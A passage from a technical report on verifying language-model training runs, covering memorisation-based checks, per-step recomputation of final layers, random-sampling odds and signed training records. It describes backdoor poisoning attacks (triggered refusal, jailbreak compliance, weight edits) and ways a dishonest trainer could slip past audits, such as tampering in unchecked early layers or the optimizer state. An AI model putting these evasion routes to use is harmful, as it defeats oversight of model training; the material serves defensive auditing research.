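Suppose the average loss on held-out text falls from 3.20 to 3.18 during a segment, while the loss on one declared example falls from 3.25 to 3.10. The example's score rises from −0.05 to 0.08, a jump of 0.13. A single jump could be due to chance, but on average the jump is largest at the checkpoint immediately after the model trains on the examples. The score then gradually falls over later segments.

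The auditor can use these jumps to check the declared data order. If the examples did not belong to the segment, about half of them should have a jump above the median for the whole training set. The probability that 65 or more out of 100 would do so by chance is about 0.2 per cent.

The jumps also limit how much data the trainer could have left out. Suppose that the auditor finds the jump below which the lowest 10 per cent of held-out examples fall. Examples that the model really trained on should fall below this line less often. Examples that the trainer skipped behave like held-out ones, so about 10 per cent of them fall below it. If the trainer skipped a fraction $\kappa$ of the segment, the share of all its examples below the line must be at least $\kappa \times 10$ per cent. Rearranged, this gives

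$$\kappa \le \lambda = \frac{\text{share of declared examples below the line}}{\text{share of held-out examples below the line}}$$

If 2 per cent of the declared examples fall below the line, the trainer could have omitted at most about 20 per cent of the segment. A high $\lambda$ does not prove that anything is missing, so the auditor treats it as a reason to replay the segment.

### What the tests caught

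Choi and colleagues simulated several kinds of cheating in the GPT-2 run described earlier, which saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The model trained on about 8.8 billion tokens of web pages and saw each page at most once. They also tested Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, whose developers had published the exact order of the training data.

One experiment imitated a glued transcript by switching from one GPT-2 run to another after the ninth checkpoint. The distance between neighbouring checkpoints jumped at the join, and the model after the join showed no memorization of data from the earlier segments. The auditor could therefore detect the switch without replaying any of the training.

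A trainer can remove the jump by inventing intermediate checkpoints on a straight line between the two runs. Choi and colleagues placed such checkpoints so that the validation loss exactly followed a normal training curve, which would have fooled an auditor who looked only at the loss. But the invented checkpoints had not memorised their latest data as real ones usually do, and testing 1 per cent of the examples was enough to show this. The same test worked on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model.

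To test for omitted data, they trained GPT-2 with 5, 50 or 95 per cent of a segment missing. $\lambda$ consistently separated these segments from honest ones across 20 random seeds. The bound also worked for the two larger Pythia models, but it was too loose to be useful for the smallest. Memorisation was generally clearer in larger models and weaker towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low. Late in training, the scores for trained and held-out examples largely overlapped in the 70-million-parameter model but remained distinct in the 1-billion-parameter model.

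Added data were harder to catch. The researchers added either 50 per cent more web text or 5 per cent more data in the form of code to one segment. The memorisation tests missed both additions, because an auditor cannot calculate a score for examples that the trainer has not declared. But the weights moved unusually far during the segment, and replay confirmed the difference. Replay also detected an addition of about 3 per cent (one thirty-second) in the smallest Pythia model.

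### Where a backdoor gets through

These additions were far larger than a backdoor needs. Five per cent of a GPT-2 segment is about 25 million tokens, whereas the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used held about 420,000, or less than 0.1 per cent of the segment. Four undeclared batches would lengthen a 1,000-step segment by only 0.4 per cent. Replay might still catch the attack, since a few poisoned batches may pull the weights in an unusual direction. But the experiments do not show that it would, and Choi and colleagues do not claim to catch inserted backdoors or small edits to the weights.

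A trainer can also weaken the warning signs. Adding data to every segment makes the weights move more in all of them, so no single segment stands out. Omitting as many examples as are added keeps the amount of training constant and may avoid the jump in the weights. Choi and colleagues also suggest that a trainer could secretly lower the learning rate for a while, which would shrink the movement caused by undeclared data. They did not test whether this damages the model.

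The protocol also does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the model often learns from text it has just generated, which the trainer cannot hash before the run begins. The protocol can handle new data that arrive in large fixed collections, because the trainer can derive a fresh seed for each collection before training on it. But this does not help when each batch depends on the model's latest answers.

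### The 1.3 per cent figure

Choi and colleagues describe their new tests as costing as little as 1.3 per cent of the original training compute. The figure covers only the calculation of losses on a small sample. The auditor takes 1 per cent of each segment's examples and calculates their loss at the checkpoints before and after the segment. Equal-sized samples of held-out examples and of training examples in general need one more calculation each, making four in all. Calculating a loss takes about a third as much compute as a training update, so the total is

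$$4 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.3\%$$

This leaves out replay, which takes much more compute. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so replaying one adds about 5.6 per cent of the training compute and brings the total to roughly 7 per cent. Replaying three brings it to 18 per cent. The complete protocol always requires the auditor to replay a few random segments, even if nothing looks suspicious. Otherwise, a trainer who added data to every segment could escape notice.

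The auditor also needs hardware that can reproduce the trainer's steps closely enough, which may be hard to get if the trainer uses unusual or proprietary equipment. The trainer has to keep all the checkpoints until the audit, and Shavit notes that each one may take up terabytes.

### Which tests could run during training

Choi and colleagues designed their protocol for finished runs and compare it to a treaty inspection of missile launchers that a country has already built. But most of the calculations for checking a given point in training need only the data and checkpoints up to that point. The table shows how early each test could work. These timings are inferred from the methods, since none of these papers tried its tests on a live run.

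| Test | Earliest possible result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, starting weights and declared data order | Before the first step | The trainer must fix the data in advance |
| Validation loss curve | At each new checkpoint | A forger can imitate a normal curve |
| Memorisation, actual data order and omitted data | At the end of each segment | The auditor cannot test undeclared examples |
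| Unusually large weight change | At the end of each segment | Only earlier segments are available for comparison |
| Proof-of-Learning's choice of the largest moves | At the end of each epoch | A forger can control which moves are largest |
| Replay of a segment | After the segment ends, plus the time to replay it | The cost limits how many segments the auditor can check |

The rule for choosing segments in Proof-of-Learning suits image classifiers, which pass through their data many times, but a language model may see most of its data only once. The GPT-2 run ended just before completing one epoch, so an auditor who waited for the epoch to end would have had no warning during training. To use the rule earlier, the auditor would have to compare weight changes within shorter periods.

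Checking during the run would make some forgeries harder. In experiments by Zhang, Liu and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues, the forgers started from a finished model and invented a series of checkpoints leading to it. A trainer who has to hand over each checkpoint as training proceeds does not yet know what the final model will be. The trainer could get around this by first training the model secretly and then presenting a forged run, but would have to pay for the secret run as well.

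How long tampering goes undetected depends mainly on how far apart the checkpoints are. If an auditor has as much hardware as the trainer, replaying one segment takes about as long as training the next. With 1,000-step segments, tampering at the start of a segment could therefore go unreported for about 2,000 steps, which is plenty of time for an attacker who needs only a few poisoned batches.

Saving more checkpoints shortens the delay but takes more storage. For future work, Choi and colleagues suggest that the auditor ask the trainer to repeat only a suspicious segment and save checkpoints at shorter intervals. The auditor would then apply the same tests to the new checkpoints. If each round divided the segment into ten parts, three rounds would narrow 1,000 steps down to one. The trainer would do most of the computing, and the auditor would replay only a few steps. Choi and colleagues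 have not tested this method.

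## How does checking one training step at a time work?

An auditor who receives checkpoints 1,000 steps apart may learn of an attack long after it has worked. In 2025, Seddik and colleagues presented Proof-of-Training-Steps, a method that checks single updates instead. The auditor starts from the trainer's latest checkpoint, repeats the next step on the declared batch and compares the results. To save time, the auditor recalculates only the model's last layers.

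### From one checkpoint to the next

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives from the layer below, which are known as activations. The LM head comes last and turns the final activations into a score for every possible next token. Let $E_t$ stand for the weights of the early layers after $t$ steps and $F_t$ for the weights of the final layers, which the auditor will check. One audit goes as follows:

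1. The trainer and the auditor both hold the checkpoint from step $t$, with the weights $(E_t, F_t)$ and the optimizer's state.
2. The trainer updates every weight and reports the new checkpoint, in which the final layers are $\tilde F_{t+1}$.
3. The auditor runs the declared batch $d$ through the whole model and computes the loss, then holds the early layers fixed and updates only the final ones.
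4. The auditor measures the distance between the two versions of the final layers.
5. If the distance exceeds the tolerance $\tau$, the auditor flags the step. Otherwise, the trainer's new checkpoint becomes the starting point for the next check.

For plain gradient descent, the auditor's update and the distance are

$$F'_{t+1} = F_t - \eta \, \nabla_F L(E_t, F_t; d), \qquad D = \lVert \tilde F_{t+1} - F'_{t+1} \rVert_2$$

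Suppose the final layers had only two weights. If the trainer reports 0.510 and −0.198 and the auditor gets 0.507 and −0.194, the weights differ by 0.003 and 0.004, and the distance between the two results is 0.005. If honest repeats of the step never differ by more than 0.001, the auditor has good reason to flag the step.

Seddik and colleagues mostly report a ratio of two distances:

$$R = \frac{\text{distance between attacker and auditor}}{\text{distance between honest trainer and auditor}}$$

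An honest trainer's ratio is close to 1. A ratio of 3 means the attacker's weights are three times as far from the auditor's as an honest trainer's would be.

The auditor needs no checkpoint older than the previous one, so the checks can begin at any point in the run. A sudden but harmless jump in the loss does not trigger an alarm, because the auditor never compares each step with earlier ones. The method should also work when training data arrive during the run, since the trainer doesn't have to declare a batch until the step that uses it.

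### Why the early layers can stay fixed for one step

An auditor can compute the correct update for the final layers without updating the early ones. In each step, the trainer calculates all the gradients before changing any weights, so changes to the early layers can't affect the final layers' update in that step. The gradient for the final layers depends on their current weights and the activations they receive from the earlier layers. The auditor starts with the same weights and batch as the trainer, and therefore gets the same activations and gradient.

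The gradient of the LM head has a simple form:

$$\nabla_H L = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)\, h_i^{\top}$$

In this standard formula, $H$ is the matrix of LM head weights, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and $N$ is the number of tokens the model must predict. At position $i$, $h_i$ holds the activations, $p_i$ holds the predicted probabilities, and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. If the declared answer begins "Your order" but the trainer secretly uses "I can't help", the update raises the scores of different tokens and so changes different rows. The LM head is therefore a reasonable place to look for an attack that alters answers, although harmless changes to the answers also alter the rows.

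The argument fails at the second step. By then, the trainer's early layers have moved by some amount $\Delta$, while the auditor's are where they were. The two gradients for the final layers now differ by roughly

$$\nabla_F L(E_t + \Delta, F) - \nabla_F L(E_t, F) \approx M \Delta$$

where the matrix $M$ describes how the final layers' gradient changes as the early weights move. If the early layers move by the same amount in the same direction each time, the error is zero in the first step, one unit in the second, two in the third and three in the fourth. The errors add up to 0, 1, 3 and 6 units after one, two, three and four steps, even if the trainer is honest.

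This is a rough calculation for plain gradient descent, but it agrees with the experiments. When Seddik and colleagues checked one to four steps at a time on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, detection got worse as the number of steps rose, which they attribute partly to the frozen early layers. An auditor who uses this method therefore needs a checkpoint from immediately before each step they check.

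Another way to deal with the error is to record what passes between the layers. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the trainer saves the activations and gradients at the boundaries between groups of layers at every step. An auditor can then recompute any group of layers over several steps, using the activations recorded at each step instead of outdated ones. If the trainer falsifies a recorded activation, it won't match the auditor's recomputation of the group below.

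Making these records slows down training, and storing them takes a lot of space. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 examples, which took 62.8 seconds without recording. With groups of four layers and 16 steps, the run took 74.0 seconds and produced 131 gigabytes of records. With smaller groups of two layers and four steps, it took 85.7 seconds and produced 201 gigabytes.

### Where the threefold saving comes from

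Counting arithmetic operations gives an estimate of the auditor's saving. Running text forward through a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about four, two to carry the error signal to the layer below and two to calculate the gradients of the weights. The forward pass is therefore about a third of a training step, and the auditor can't skip any of it, because the final layers depend on the activations from all the layers below.

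Let $f$ be the share of this work that belongs to the final layers. A check then costs, as a fraction of a full step,

$$\frac{2 + 4f}{6} = \frac{1 + 2f}{3}$$

Checking the LM head alone takes only $(1+f)/3$ as much compute as training, because the auditor doesn't have to carry the error signal any further down. In either case, this fraction can't fall below one third, which agrees well with Seddik and colleagues' report that a check was sometimes three times as fast as training.

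Their example of the threefold speed-up is the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon3-1B. The sizes in its published settings file, Hugging Face's *Falcon3-1B-Instruct / config.json*, imply about 1.67 billion parameters, 268 million of them in the LM head. By the count above, checking the LM head takes about 40 per cent of a training step, a 2.5-fold speed-up. The measured gain may be larger because the auditor also skips the optimizer's work on the frozen weights, which the count leaves out. If the auditor checks five more layers as well, the check takes 61 per cent of a step and the speed-up falls to about 1.6.

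Seddik and colleagues write that adding a few layers, or 3.7 per cent of Falcon3-1B's parameters, greatly improved detection. Based on the sizes in the settings file, 3.7 per cent is roughly one layer, and five layers hold about 19 per cent.

### Models that use one matrix twice

The saving is smaller for many small models because they also use the LM head's weights as the input embedding, the table that turns each input token into the numbers for the first layer. Some developers share one matrix this way to reduce memory use. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists shared matrices for the 0.5-billion- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and NVIDIA's *Model Information* page lists them for Llama-3.2-1B. Of the four models that Seddik and colleagues tested, only Falcon3-1B keeps the two matrices separate.

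The gradient of a shared matrix has two parts:

$$\nabla_H L = G_{\text{output}} + G_{\text{input}}$$

The auditor can calculate the first part at the top of the model, but getting the second requires carrying the error signal down through every layer to the input. This adds another third of a training step's computation, so the check takes about $(2+f)/3$ of a step and can be at most 1.5 times as fast as training.

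The table gives estimates for checking the LM head alone. The layer sizes for Llama come from a copy of its settings file on Hugging Face, and those for Qwen from *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026).

| Model | Shared matrix | LM head's share of all parameters | Cost of a check, relative to a full step | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-1B | No | 16% | 40% | 2.5 |
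| Llama-3.2-1B | Yes | 21% | 74% | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Yes | 28% | 76% | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Yes | 15% | 72% | 1.4 |

An auditor could reduce the computation by ignoring the input part. An honest trainer's matrix would then differ from the auditor's only in the rows for tokens that appear in the batch, because the input part is zero everywhere else. A batch of 16 sequences of 128 tokens contains at most 2,048 different tokens, and Qwen2.5's vocabulary has about 152,000, so the auditor could still compare nearly 99 per cent of the rows. This shortcut follows from the structure of the gradient but would need testing.

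Larger models should allow bigger savings. Qwen2.5-7B does not share a matrix between its input embeddings and its LM head, and the LM head holds only about 7 per cent of the parameters, so the estimated compute for a check falls to 36 per cent of that for a training step. But the auditor also checks a smaller part of the model.

Even if each check used the minimum compute, checking all 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run that Choi and colleagues studied would take as much compute as 6,000 training steps. An auditor with similar hardware could still keep up with the trainer, since each check would finish before the next training step did.

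The measured times also leave out the transfer of checkpoints, because Seddik and colleagues didn't save any during their controlled experiments, to make them faster. In a real audit of Llama-3.2-1B, the trainer would have to send about 2.5 gigabytes of weights after every step, at two bytes per weight. AdamW's running averages for the LM head add about 2.1 gigabytes, at four bytes per number. The transfers would total about 82 terabytes over 18,000 steps, although the auditor could delete each checkpoint after using it.

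### What the experiments caught

Seddik and colleagues fine-tuned the four models on instructions, using AdamW, a learning rate of 0.00005 and sequences of up to 128 tokens. They ran each experiment several times on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU. Their attack followed BadNets, an early backdoor method in which the attacker adds a fixed trigger to some training examples and changes their target answers.

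The first experiment measured how much of a batch had to be poisoned for the attacks to work. With a tenth of the batch poisoned, the targeted-refusal attack made Llama-3.2-1B refuse 56.4 per cent of requests that contained the trigger. With a quarter poisoned, it refused 88.1 per cent, and most of the models refused between 69 and 88 per cent.

The jailbreak attack, which trains a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, generally needed more poisoned data. Its success rate on Qwen2.5-0.5B passed 60 per cent only when three quarters of the batch was poisoned. At that level, Falcon3-1B complied with 17.3 per cent of triggered requests, while the other models' rates were near or above 45 per cent.

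Next, the trainer claimed to have used a clean batch and the auditor recomputed the LM head. With 10 per cent of the batch poisoned, the distance ratio rose clearly above 1 for every model except Llama-3.2-1B, whose ratio rose only at 50 per cent. An attacker could therefore poison a quarter of Llama's batch and reach 88.1 per cent refusal without clearly changing the LM head's ratio. When the researchers also recomputed one, three or five of the layers just below the LM head, they could detect smaller amounts of poison, including in Llama. They do not explain why poisoning changed the ratio for Llama's LM head so little. The shared matrix cannot be the whole reason, because both Qwen models also have one.

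The Llama result also weakens the claim that the LM head is especially sensitive to backdoors, because if the auditor detects more after adding layers, those layers must also contain useful evidence. A better reason to start with the LM head is that recomputing it takes little work, at least when it does not share weights with the input embedding.

Seddik and colleagues argue that their method limits an attack's success by forcing the attacker to use less poison. The 10 per cent result supports this for most of the models they tested. But the detection tests did not include shares of poison below 10 per cent, so they do not show how well an attack works just below the level the auditor can detect.

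In the last set of tests, the trainer reported one step but secretly took up to three more on poisoned batches. The auditor detected every case. With three undeclared steps on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the distance was more than three times as large as after a single poisoned step. It was about the same whether 10 per cent or all of each batch was poisoned. The auditor was therefore probably detecting the extra training rather than the poison, and undeclared steps on clean data should produce a similar distance.

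Souly and colleagues used four fully poisoned batches to plant a backdoor. A trainer who hides all four behind one declared step should be easy to catch, because doing so leaves a large gap. The trainer could avoid that gap by declaring four clean batches and replacing each with a poisoned one, but would then face four separate checks.

### How much a distance ratio proves

An auditor can conclude little from a ratio without knowing how much honest results vary. Suppose an attack gives a ratio of 1.5. The auditor can be almost certain that something is wrong if honest steps vary by only 1 per cent, but 1.5 is an ordinary value if they often vary by a factor of two. Seddik and colleagues report distance ratios but not the rates of false alarms or missed attacks.

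In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, the same researchers (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) write that their method catches 90 per cent of malicious steps at 30 per cent of the cost of training. Their 2025 paper supports the cost figure for some models but does not give the detection rate. The 2026 experiments do not test that rate either, but build it into a simulated checker for a small image classifier. The accompanying mathematical model does not include false alarms. Seddik and colleagues also consider it too expensive to check every step, and have their simulated auditor check a tenth of them.

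If the 90 per cent detection rate were right and the misses were independent, all four substituted batches would escape detection in one attack out of 10,000. But the misses would probably not be independent, because a trainer who finds a type of poisoned batch that stays below the tolerance can use it every time.

The ratio also does not show that the auditor has found a backdoor. If the trainer replaces a share $p$ of the batch, keeping the rest the same, the gradient changes by

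$$\nabla L(\tilde d) - \nabla L(d) = p\,(\bar g_{\text{new}} - \bar g_{\text{old}})$$

where $\bar g_{\text{new}}$ is the average gradient of the new examples and $\bar g_{\text{old}}$ that of the examples they replaced. The formula holds for clean replacements too, and they will also move the weights away from the auditor's. To find out whether backdoors leave a distinctive mark, researchers would have to compare a swap of clean for poisoned examples with a swap of clean for other clean ones.

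Any undeclared replacement is a breach to an auditor who only wants to know whether the trainer followed the recipe. But a fault in the data-loading software could trigger the same alarm as sabotage. To distinguish a fault from sabotage, the auditor would have to inspect the data actually used or the model's behaviour.

The formula also shows that the distance shrinks as the amount of poison decreases. Under plain gradient descent, replacing 1 per cent of the batch instead of 10 per cent makes the distance ten times smaller, while the rounding differences stay the same. Whether an auditor could still detect the poison depends on how small those differences are.

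Jin and colleagues searched for the smallest weight changes that would plant a backdoor or alter a chosen output. The changes they found were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors from recomputing honest training, even in bfloat16, a low-precision number format common in training. This is somewhat encouraging, but a full backdoor added in one edit is easier to detect than one built up from many small changes, and the auditor has to recompute the layers that changed.

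### Tampering below the checked layers

If an auditor checks only the final layers, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in the early ones. The trainer could carry out the declared step correctly, then freeze the final layers and continue training the early ones on poisoned data. The reported final layers would still match the auditor's. The next check would start from the trainer's checkpoint, which already contains the altered early layers, so it would pass as well. The trainer could repeat this at every step without increasing the measured distance.

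The protocol's design implies that this attack is possible, but Seddik and colleagues did not test it. In their experiments, the attacker trained the whole model on the poisoned batch, so the final layers changed along with the rest. For Falcon3-1B, an auditor who recomputes only the LM head leaves 84 per cent of the parameters unchecked. Recomputing five more layers as well still leaves about 65 per cent unchecked.

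A trainer can also edit early weights directly. Jin and colleagues tested their audit on BadEdit, a method that writes a backdoor into a model by changing selected weights. They found large deviations when they recomputed the affected groups of layers, but an auditor who checked only other layers would have missed them.

The auditor could sometimes recompute lower layers, or the whole step, without warning the trainer. Checking lower layers takes more computation because the auditor has to backpropagate the error signal to them. For a group of layers near the bottom of the model, computing the forward pass and this signal takes about two thirds of the computation in a training step. The method of Jin and colleagues avoids most of this work only because the trainer has already recorded the activations and gradients between the groups.

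### AdamW's unusual first step

The experiments may also depend on where in the run the check takes place, because AdamW's two running averages start at zero. For a weight with gradient $g$, they change as follows:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

The optimizer then moves the weight by

$$-\eta \, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

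where the hats mark a correction for averages that began at zero and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. AdamW also shrinks each weight slightly, but it does so equally for the trainer and the auditor.

At the first step after a fresh start, $\hat m$ equals the gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ equals its absolute value. The optimizer therefore moves nearly every weight by the same amount, $\eta$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Replacing part of the batch makes a difference to a weight only if it changes that sign, and the trainer's and auditor's values then differ by $2\eta$. If the signs of $k$ weights change, the distance is

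$$D \approx 2\eta\sqrt{k}$$

Llama-3.2-1B has about 263 million weights in its LM head. With a learning rate of 0.00005, the distance is about 0.16 if the gradient changes sign for one weight in a hundred, and 1.15 if it changes sign for half of them. A sign change counts as much for a weight with a tiny gradient as for one with a large gradient. Rounding can change the sign of a gradient close to zero, so honest runs can differ more than under plain gradient descent.

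Later in a run, the averages contain many earlier gradients. With the usual setting of $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the current batch contributes a tenth of $m_t$, so a substituted batch moves the weights roughly a tenth as far from the auditor's as it would at the first step. Rounding also has a smaller effect, because a tiny change in the gradient no longer reverses a weight's whole movement. The distance ratio could therefore rise or fall.

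AdamW's averages normally start at zero in fine-tuning. If Seddik and colleagues started this way, their single-step results describe AdamW's first update and may not hold mid-run. They argue that their method should work at different points in training because they tested it on models that had finished pretraining. Those models had well-trained weights, but the optimizer's averages are a separate part of the training state. To test the method mid-run, an experiment would have to run the optimizer honestly for a few hundred steps before introducing the poisoned batch.

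A dishonest trainer can also tamper with the averages. A false value in $m_t$ keeps pushing the weights in the trainer's chosen direction even if every declared batch is clean. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, about 35 per cent of the false value remains after ten steps. The auditor therefore has to recompute both the averages and the weights for the checked layers and compare them with the trainer's.

*ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for checking hired fine-tuning services, includes both averages in the saved training state, along with the learning-rate schedule and the position in the dataset.

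Another difficulty is gradient clipping, which many training programs use to scale down the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit. That length includes the early layers, whose gradients the auditor has not calculated, so the auditor must either accept the trainer's figure for the length or run a full backward pass. At AdamW's first step, the scaling almost cancels out because the update depends almost entirely on the signs of the gradient's entries. At later steps, the scaling affects how much the current batch counts in AdamW's running averages, so a false figure could change the result.

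### Other models and kinds of training

Seddik and colleagues say their method has limited compatibility with LoRA, a way to fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains small extra matrices inside some of the layers, usually not in the LM head. The trainer's LM head then stays the same whatever data the trainer uses, so the measured distance is zero. In principle, an auditor could recompute the extra matrices in the last few layers instead, since the argument about gradients applies to them too. *ReplayAudit* is designed for LoRA and replays selected steps from the saved training state.

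The method also assumes that the trainer and the auditor use identical hardware. Seddik and colleagues tested it only on small models during instruction fine-tuning, and they say it still needs testing on larger models and in pretraining and reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, the auditor would also have to check where the batch came from. The model writes answers during training, and a reward determines which ones the next update encourages. A trainer could invent an answer, declare it as the model's own and carry out the update correctly. The recomputed layers would match, so the auditor would have to regenerate some answers and recalculate their rewards to catch the fraud.

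## Can the auditor check only a random sample of steps?

Checking every step adds at least a third to the training compute, even when the auditor recomputes only the last layers. Fully replaying one step in a hundred adds about 1 per cent, but the auditor may then miss an attack. The chance of missing it depends on how many steps the trainer altered.

### The odds of catching a bad step

Suppose the auditor replays each step with probability $p$, deciding separately for each one, and the trainer has tampered with $k$ steps. One bad step escapes with probability $1-p$, and all $k$ escape with probability $(1-p)^k$. The auditor therefore catches the attack with probability

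$$P = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The average number of bad steps up to the alarm, $M$, follows from a similar argument. The first bad step always happens. With probability $1-p$ the auditor misses it, and the wait starts again:

$$M = 1 + (1-p)M, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M = \frac{1}{p}$$

If the auditor checks a random 1 per cent of steps, they have about a 92 per cent chance of catching a trainer who alters 250 batches and about a 5 per cent chance of catching one who alters five. If an attack continues indefinitely, the auditor detects it after 100 altered steps on average.

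| Altered steps | 1% of steps checked | 5% checked | 10% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9% | 18.5% | 34.4% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 22.6% | 41.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 92.3% | 99.5% |
| 250 | 91.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Average number of bad steps up to the alarm | 100 | 20 | 10 |

Souly and colleagues planted their gibberish backdoor with 250 documents and failed with 100. If a trainer secretly added one such document to each of 250 batches, an auditor who checked a random 1 per cent of steps would have a 63 per cent chance of detecting the attack by the hundredth poisoned batch. Their other attack fully poisoned just four batches, and the same auditor would have a 96 per cent chance of missing it. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching it, the auditor would have to replay about 44 per cent of all steps. Random sampling therefore works much better against an attack spread over many steps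 than against one concentrated in a few.

The formula assumes that a replay always exposes a bad step. This assumption is least certain for the spread-out attack, because a single document makes up so little of its batch. If each replay had a 50 per cent chance of detecting the change, $p$ would become $p/2$, and the chance of catching 250 altered batches would fall from 92 to 71 per cent. The chance could fall to zero if the trainer found poison that always stayed within the tolerance.

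The formula also assumes that the auditor draws each step independently. An auditor who instead picks exactly $s$ steps out of $N$ catches the attack with probability

$$P = 1 - \binom{N-k}{s} \bigg/ \binom{N}{s}$$

which gives nearly the same answer. *ReplayAudit* works this out for 10 steps out of 200: the auditor catches one bad step 5.0 per cent of the time, five 22.8 per cent and ten 40.9 per cent.

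The numbers change more if the auditor samples whole segments between checkpoints, because $k$ is then the number of segments that contain tampering. If a trainer puts all 250 bad steps in one 1,000-step segment, $k$ is 1, and an auditor who replays 1 per cent of segments has a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

### Why the trainer must fix the records first

A trainer who knew which steps the auditor would check could cheat only in the others. Even if the auditor draws the sample after training, a trainer who can still edit the records could recompute a requested step honestly and hand over the clean version. The trainer therefore has to commit to the records, or seal them, before the auditor draws the sample.

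Each sealed record usually contains a hash of the record before it, so changing one record breaks every later link. The records also tie the weights at the end of one step to those at the start of the next. Without that tie, a trainer could make an undeclared update between two steps, and both steps would still pass a replay.

The trainer must not be able to influence the draw either. If the draw were computed only from the records, by a formula the trainer could run, the trainer could keep changing some harmless detail, such as a random seed, until the draw missed the bad step. If the auditor checked 1 per cent of steps, the first attempt would usually succeed. *ReplayAudit* proposes using drand, a public service that publishes random numbers on a fixed schedule. The auditor combines a hash of the records with the first number drand publishes after the records are sealed, and the result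 determines which steps to replay.

A trainer might repeat the whole training run until an audit happened to miss the tampering. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, prevent this by giving each run a single-use number and treating an abandoned run as a failed one. They add that repeated attempts would be impractical anyway, because a trainer would need about 100 full runs to get one past an auditor who checks 1 per cent of steps. The sampling formula gives a much lower figure. At that rate of checking, a run with 250 bad steps escapes about once in 12 attempts, and a run with four usually escapes on the first. The protection therefore comes from the single-use number.

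### A signed record of every step

Liu and Sharma designed their method to let researchers prove how they had trained a model without others repeating the run. A program on the trainer's machine records every step and replays a random sample of them during training. The auditor needs no graphics processors to check the finished records.

The first record contains hashes of the starting weights, the optimizer's starting state and the update program, which is the compiled code that turns one set of weights into the next. The program has a size limit, because otherwise a trainer could hide training data inside it. Each step then goes as follows:

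1. The recording program writes down short fingerprints of the current weights and optimizer state, and a hash of the batch.
2. The trainer performs the update, and the program adds fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. The program draws a random number from a hash of everything recorded so far, mixed with a secret that the trainer does not have.
4. If the number falls below $p$, the program restores the old weights and optimizer state and repeats the step with the sealed update program.
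5. It compares the two results, signs the record and discards the signing key, so that nobody can use the key to sign a different version later.

### The fingerprint of the weights

Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, and an ordinary hash would change completely with any rounding difference. Liu and Sharma shrink each weight matrix $\theta$ to a "sketch" $\theta Q$, where $Q$ is a fixed, narrow matrix with $l$ columns, and then hash the sketch.

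A change $\delta$ to one row of the weights is invisible in the sketch only if $\delta Q = 0$, which gives $l$ equations that the changed weights must satisfy. Because $Q$ comes from random numbers, any $l$ of its rows are independent, so no nonzero change to $l$ or fewer weights can satisfy them all. A hidden change must therefore alter at least $l+1$ weights in each row it touches. In a layer with 2,048 weights per row and a sketch 1 per cent as wide, $l$ is 21, so a hidden change must alter at least 22 weights in each of those rows.

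That rules out tiny edits, but the trainer can still move the weights in more than 2,000 directions per row without changing the sketch. Replay is supposed to catch these movements, but to save space and time, the program compares only the sketches, one randomly chosen weight and the whole optimizer state. If a change affects neither the sketch nor the optimizer state, the proof guarantees only a chance of detection proportional to the share of weights changed. If a trainer hides one such edit in a matrix that holds 4 per cent of the model's weights, and the auditor checks 1 per cent of steps, the chance of catching it is $0.01 \times 0.04$, or 0.04 per cent.

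This weakness follows from the equations in the proof. It matters less for poisoned batches, because training on a different batch also changes AdamW's running averages, which the replay compares in full. The simple sampling formula then applies.

Liu and Sharma tested how hard it is to hide an edit to a model with 100 million parameters. They played an attacker who trains honestly, then alters the finished weights with knowledge of the $Q$ matrices, which are public. The attacker tried to change the model's predictions on one set of 64-token sequences while preserving its predictions on another set and keeping the sketch the same. In one version, the attacker made only changes that should cancel out in the sketch. The sketch still differed by more than the allowed rounding error in every case they plotted.

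This result is surprising because such changes would leave no trace in exact arithmetic. The differences probably came from rounding in the attacker's calculations, and a more careful attacker might reduce them. As a second safeguard, the program hashes all the weights of released checkpoints.

### What Liu and Sharma's tests caught

In the main tests, Liu and Sharma replaced, added or removed training sequences while the program checked 1 per cent of steps. The program caught nearly every attack at the amounts of poison that earlier studies had found effective, and its detection rates closely matched those the theory predicted. It also detected added data, which the memorisation tests of Choi and colleagues had missed.

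But in these tests the altered sequences were spread evenly over the run, so random sampling had many chances to find one. The formula predicts that four poisoned batches would escape detection about 96 per cent of the time, and its close match with the test results suggests that this is right.

Tests of the recording program's overhead covered models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. At the largest size, on two NVIDIA H100 GPUs with 1 per cent of steps checked, training took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much memory. Most of the extra time is spent copying the optimizer state out of the GPU, in case a replay needs it, and writing the records. In a short comparison on the same hardware, the loss was identical with and without the program, so the program did not alter the training. The records take up a lot of space, but the auditor can check them as they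 arrive, using a constant amount of memory.

### A program the trainer must not break

The method depends on a recording program that runs on the trainer's own computer. The program uses secret keys to sign the records and randomly select the steps to check. A trainer who extracted the keys could sign a false history or predict which steps the program would check.

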